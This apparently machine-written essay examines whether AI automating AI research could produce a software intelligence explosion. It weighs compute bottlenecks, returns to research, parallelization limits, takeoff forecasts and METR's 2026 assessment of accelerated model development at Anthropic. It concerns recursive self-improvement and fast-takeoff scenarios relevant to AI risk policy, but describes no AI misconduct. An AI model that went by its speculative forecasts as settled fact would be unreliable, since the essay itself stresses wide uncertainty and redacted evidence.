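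The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half as much experiment compute to reach the same score. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This supports Davidson's view that good thinking can replace some experiments. In a further test, Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The compute budget also excluded the model's own thinking, and a lab with a fixed number of chips would have to take that compute from something else.

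The problems were easier to work on than most frontier research because each ran on one chip, had a quick, reliable score, and came with the question already chosen. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a small improvement was noise. The quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of the recent acceleration.

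None of the 540 model submissions that were classified contained a component new to the research literature. None of the human submissions did either, so a single chip and 40 hours may be too little for invention.

Models may be weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

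### What happens to r when compute is fixed

A rough 2025 calculation by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill shows how much depends on experiment compute. They assumed that software progress was threefold a year, the older estimate that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also uses. This is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. OpenAI's compute was growing 3.7-fold a year (a continuous rate of about 1.3), and its staff 2.3-fold (about 0.85).

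Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of two thirds when combining the two inputs. In a competitive market, an input's weight should match its share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which gives compute a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises the share to about 75%. Two thirds is about midway between these estimates.

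Research input therefore grew at (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85), or about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. But if the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed, only the labour third of the input grows. The effective r is then a third of 0.96, or 0.32, which is too low to sustain the loop.

With Ho's later guess of tenfold software progress a year, the same calculation gives an r of 2.0, which looks like a clear case for an explosion. Adjusting for compute lowers r to 0.67, which still implies a fizzle. Software progress would have to exceed 30-fold a year to bring the adjusted r up to 1. On these inputs, the weight on compute matters more than whether progress is threefold or tenfold a year.

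The calculation may be too pessimistic. OpenAI also uses ideas from outside the company, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including that research would lower the growth of the input and raise r. The calculation also assumes that σ is 1 and that an experiment is equally useful whoever designs it. If models keep getting better at choosing experiments, as they did in *TasteVal*, a fixed number of chips will produce more useful results every year, which could offset much of the penalty.

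Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers could learn little more from the historical data and should run experiments instead, such as giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. Another experiment would test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, but very few organisations could do this because testing a method at frontier scale costs as much as a frontier training run. Ho and Whitfill also wanted to know how much software progress comes from better data.

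### Does past scaling inflate r?

The figures for software progress may be too high for this purpose, because they include extra savings that scale-dependent methods brought as training runs grew, which would disappear on fixed hardware. Using the work of Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if they had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Since r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, the slower rate would cut r nearly in half. Even that rate depends almost entirely on one invention, the transformer.

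Davidson (2026) accepted the objection in November in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, but argued that the effect is probably small. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company measures an efficiency gain of about 3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, r would fall by only about a quarter.

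The correction is small because the company compares each year's methods with the previous year's. Both sets include the transformer, so its growing advantage over older designs doesn't count as new progress. I find this convincing for a company that measures its progress this way. But most published estimates compare models over much longer periods and could be inflated by much more. Davidson asked companies to publish the figures needed to settle this.

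His correction also leaves out how researchers find new methods. Engineers in 2026 had more compute to search with than engineers in 2025, and some methods look useful only in large runs. Eth and Davidson suggested in 2025 that each increase in scale may give researchers a new set of easy discoveries that they would not get on fixed hardware. But Forethought notes that if AI takes over research when training runs are already far larger than today's, it may find many methods that nobody could have discovered before.

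The two sides of this argument disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ho thinks compute bottlenecks will probably prevent an explosion, but he told Epoch AI readers there was still about a 15% chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. In 2025, Davidson put the chance of a very similar outcome without new hardware at 10–40%.

### Dividing the work

Even with plenty of compute, a lab might not be able to use millions of AI researchers at once. The growth equation assumes that doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, however large the workforce is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them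 and test them, and some of these steps must come before others.

AI research has the same problem, because a training run is partly a sequence of calculations, each of which depends on the one before. More chips let a lab run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten this sequence. Better software can make runs faster. Eth and Davidson suggest that a lab whose training became 30 times more efficient could use part of the gain to finish its runs three times faster and the rest to train a model ten times larger. In *TasteVal*, models ran one experiment at a time and saved time by needing fewer rounds.

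The researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI systems have some advantages over people here, since new copies can start with everything existing copies know, without years of training, and copies can share code and results. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain when AI takes over from human researchers. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

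The outcome then depends on how quickly labs get better at dividing up research. If this ability keeps pace with the growing AI workforce, the usual condition on r still holds. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

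Hardly anyone has measured whether AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents a fixed amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small GPT-2-style model more efficiently. Researchers could see at what team size the extra agents start mostly repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools let larger teams stay useful.

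## What does each view forecast, and what do measurements inside the labs show?

Forecasters have had to guess how well AI researchers would use a fixed stock of chips. Most combine this guess with assumptions about hardware and spending in a model, and small changes to the guess can shift the forecast by decades.

### Forecasts that start from compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, biological anchors, uses the brain to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system. The low anchor is the computation one brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10^24 FLOP. The high anchor is the computation that all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, roughly 10^41. Cotra put most of her weight on figures in between. She then projected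 hardware prices, budgets and software to estimate when a developer could afford the training run, and her median was about 2050.

Cotra's assumption about software now looks much too cautious. She expected better methods to halve the compute required for training every two to three years. Over ten years, halving it every two and a half years reduces it by a factor of 16, while the threefold yearly progress in Epoch AI's older estimate reduces it by a factor of 59,000. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040.

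Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept Cotra's framework and added a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the work on software and chips, so effective compute grows faster. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* reports his median as 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Much of the uncertainty is about how much more compute the hardest tasks need than the easiest ones.

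In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden asked how fast and how large a software intelligence explosion would be if AI could do all the research. Their model has three main inputs, each estimated as a range: the initial jump in the speed of software progress (2- to 32-fold), the returns to software research, r (0.4 to 3.6), and how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits (6 to 16 orders of magnitude). They estimated a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. If the initial jump is large enough, AI could exceed three years of progress in under a year even if r doesn't stay above 1.

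*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) accounts for how long each round of the feedback loop takes, which economic models tend to leave out. If each round includes a long training run, progress can be faster than exponential without shooting up towards infinity, which would require the time per round to fall rapidly towards zero.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes automated research leading to superintelligence within about three years. That December, the same team released a more detailed model, the AI Futures model. It first forecasts when AI will be able to replace a lab's programmers, by extrapolating the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. It then forecasts when AI will match the best researchers at choosing experiments, and finally how quickly AI will progress after that. Labour and compute for experiments both limit research at every stage.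 The model put the automation of coding about three years later than the team's previous model had, mainly because the team now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Anthropic's 2026 measurements are directly relevant to that revision.

### Forecasts that wait for an idea

The idea-centric view produces both the fastest forecasts and some of the slowest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, criticised biological anchors in 2021, arguing that AI need not use computation the way a brain does. He thought the right algorithm could suddenly make a large difference. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he defended "foom", a very rapid takeoff. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes a description of it as happening "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

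Steven Byrnes reached a similar forecast in 2025 by thinking about the brain. He doubts that language models will scale to superintelligence, and expects somebody to discover a learning algorithm more like the brain's. Since a brain uses so little power, the system might need only a handful of chips. Byrnes also expects that it will take very little further research to get from a version that looks unimpressive to one that is superintelligent, so a small team could build superintelligence before most people noticed.

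Someone can share all of Byrnes's doubts about language models and conclude that there is plenty of time. Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns like a person assumes that researchers still have to find the missing principle. The disagreement is about what happens after they find it. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but the transformer is a poor precedent for a sudden takeoff, because its advantage was modest in small models and grew over years of scaling. Byrnes can reply that the transformer is not the kind of algorithm he meant. That makes his forecast hard to test in advance, since steady progress in language models is not evidence for or against it.

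### How strong is the feedback loop?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* multiplies three numbers to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself with present systems. The first is the returns to research, which the paper sets at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research productivity rises for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how many points a gain in software efficiency adds. Making software 2.7 times as efficient, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, adds about 6.5 points.

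Progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if the product is above 1, which requires each point to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The paper estimates the actual gain at about 9% per point by spreading a fourfold productivity gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive.

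A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 60% of the necessary strength, each unit of progress produces another 0.6 units, which produce 0.36 more, and so on. If the other inputs, people and chips, keep growing at their old rates, total progress eventually reaches about 2.5 times what it would have been without the loop. So the pace of progress can double even with a loop that would die out if those inputs stopped growing.

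The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from being of little use to considerable use, so the most recent points were probably worth more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But the paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate, and it treats a gain in labour as a gain in all research inputs.

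Those two problems matter when comparing the paper with the technology writer Ramez Naam, who has claimed that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The paper's headline figures imply only about 1.7 times. Naam's range does not appear in the paper, but its formula can produce a gap that large. If labour accounts for only a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, 9% a point becomes 3% and the shortfall is about fivefold. If the true gain in labour was also twofold instead of fourfold, the shortfall is about tenfold. Naam may not have reasoned this way, but the two estimates can differ by that much even if both assume the loop works the same way.

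METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a controlled trial, which would be better evidence than self-reports. Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Even if that speed-up held for all research, it would meet the 15% threshold only if the two models were less than four points apart on the index. The task also suits AI unusually well, because anyone can check a script's running time.

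Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open language models, expects this kind of task to be the exception. He accepts that AI now helps to build AI but calls this "lossy self-improvement". Agents are good at lowering a single number, while the people who build a frontier model have to balance many goals. Running more agents in parallel brings more repetition, and people still have to decide which results to pursue and who gets the chips. Lambert therefore expects rapid progress to continue without a fast takeoff. His argument resembles Trammell's about dividing up research, but he puts more weight on the complexity of a lab's daily work.

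### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this friction is enough to prevent acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

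METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which might mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

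METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That counts against Lambert's view, at least for the kind of progress that benchmarks measure. AI still could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

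Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which the company said was to avoid helping other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The evidence for the 80% figure is also missing, so that figure is much weaker public evidence than the 1.9.

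Even the published trend has another possible explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had already begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be responsible. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had learned to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps the same method reached Anthropic later. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which supports the usual explanation of the earlier speedup.

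A new training method would change the slope of the progress curve once, while AI that keeps getting better at research should keep making it steeper. In the public data, nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line on each side of the break, but the points are few and noisy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it harder to explain the trend as a single jump with the release of Mythos. The added data still don't rule out a lasting change of slope from a new method.

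The distinction matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met if the company expects or observes capabilities improving at twice their fastest sustained earlier rate, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might meet this threshold imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

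### How much faster must the researchers be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for the researchers. Cotra now works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capabilities depend on training compute and software, and METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, so software has to supply all the extra progress. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. If software normally contributes two thirds of the total, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

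The second step is to work out how much labour the faster software progress would take. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so if experiment compute follows its previous trend, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the gain would be about tenfold after several months. She means that each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

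The result of the second step depends heavily on the weight given to labour. The range is 8 to 27 with the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill used, and about 3.5 to 7 with a weight of 0.55.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, close to her estimate. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain of this kind for an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even that very unlikely. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the code was of similar quality, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. This is a firmer lower bound than the self-reports provide, but it is far below Cotra's estimate.

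Her calculation also assumes that experiment compute did not grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably did. METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover experiment compute. When researchers can produce and code many more ideas, a lab gains more from each chip they use, so it has a strong incentive to give them more.

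Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labour K times as productive and the lab responds by increasing experiment compute K-fold, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI makes AI directly responsible for 44% of the total and experiment compute for 36%, with the remaining 20% still due to other causes.

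The equal increase assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the lab the same as the last, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. That is probably false, because Anthropic would have to find more chips in a tight market or take them from training and from paying customers. But in Tadepalli's model, AI's share returns to the original 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rises steeply, about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

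METR could also have counted the extra experiments as an effect of AI, since nobody would have run them without AI to write the code. If they are counted that way, Tadepalli and METR may agree about what happened. The choice still matters for Cotra's calculation. If labour and experiment compute both rose K-fold, software progress would too, and researchers would need to be only 2 to 3 times as productive, rather than 4 to 9 times, to explain the initial doubling.

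Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if each gain in labour needs a matching gain in experiment compute, Anthropic could follow that curve only by getting more and more chips for research, and the supply of chips would again help set the pace.
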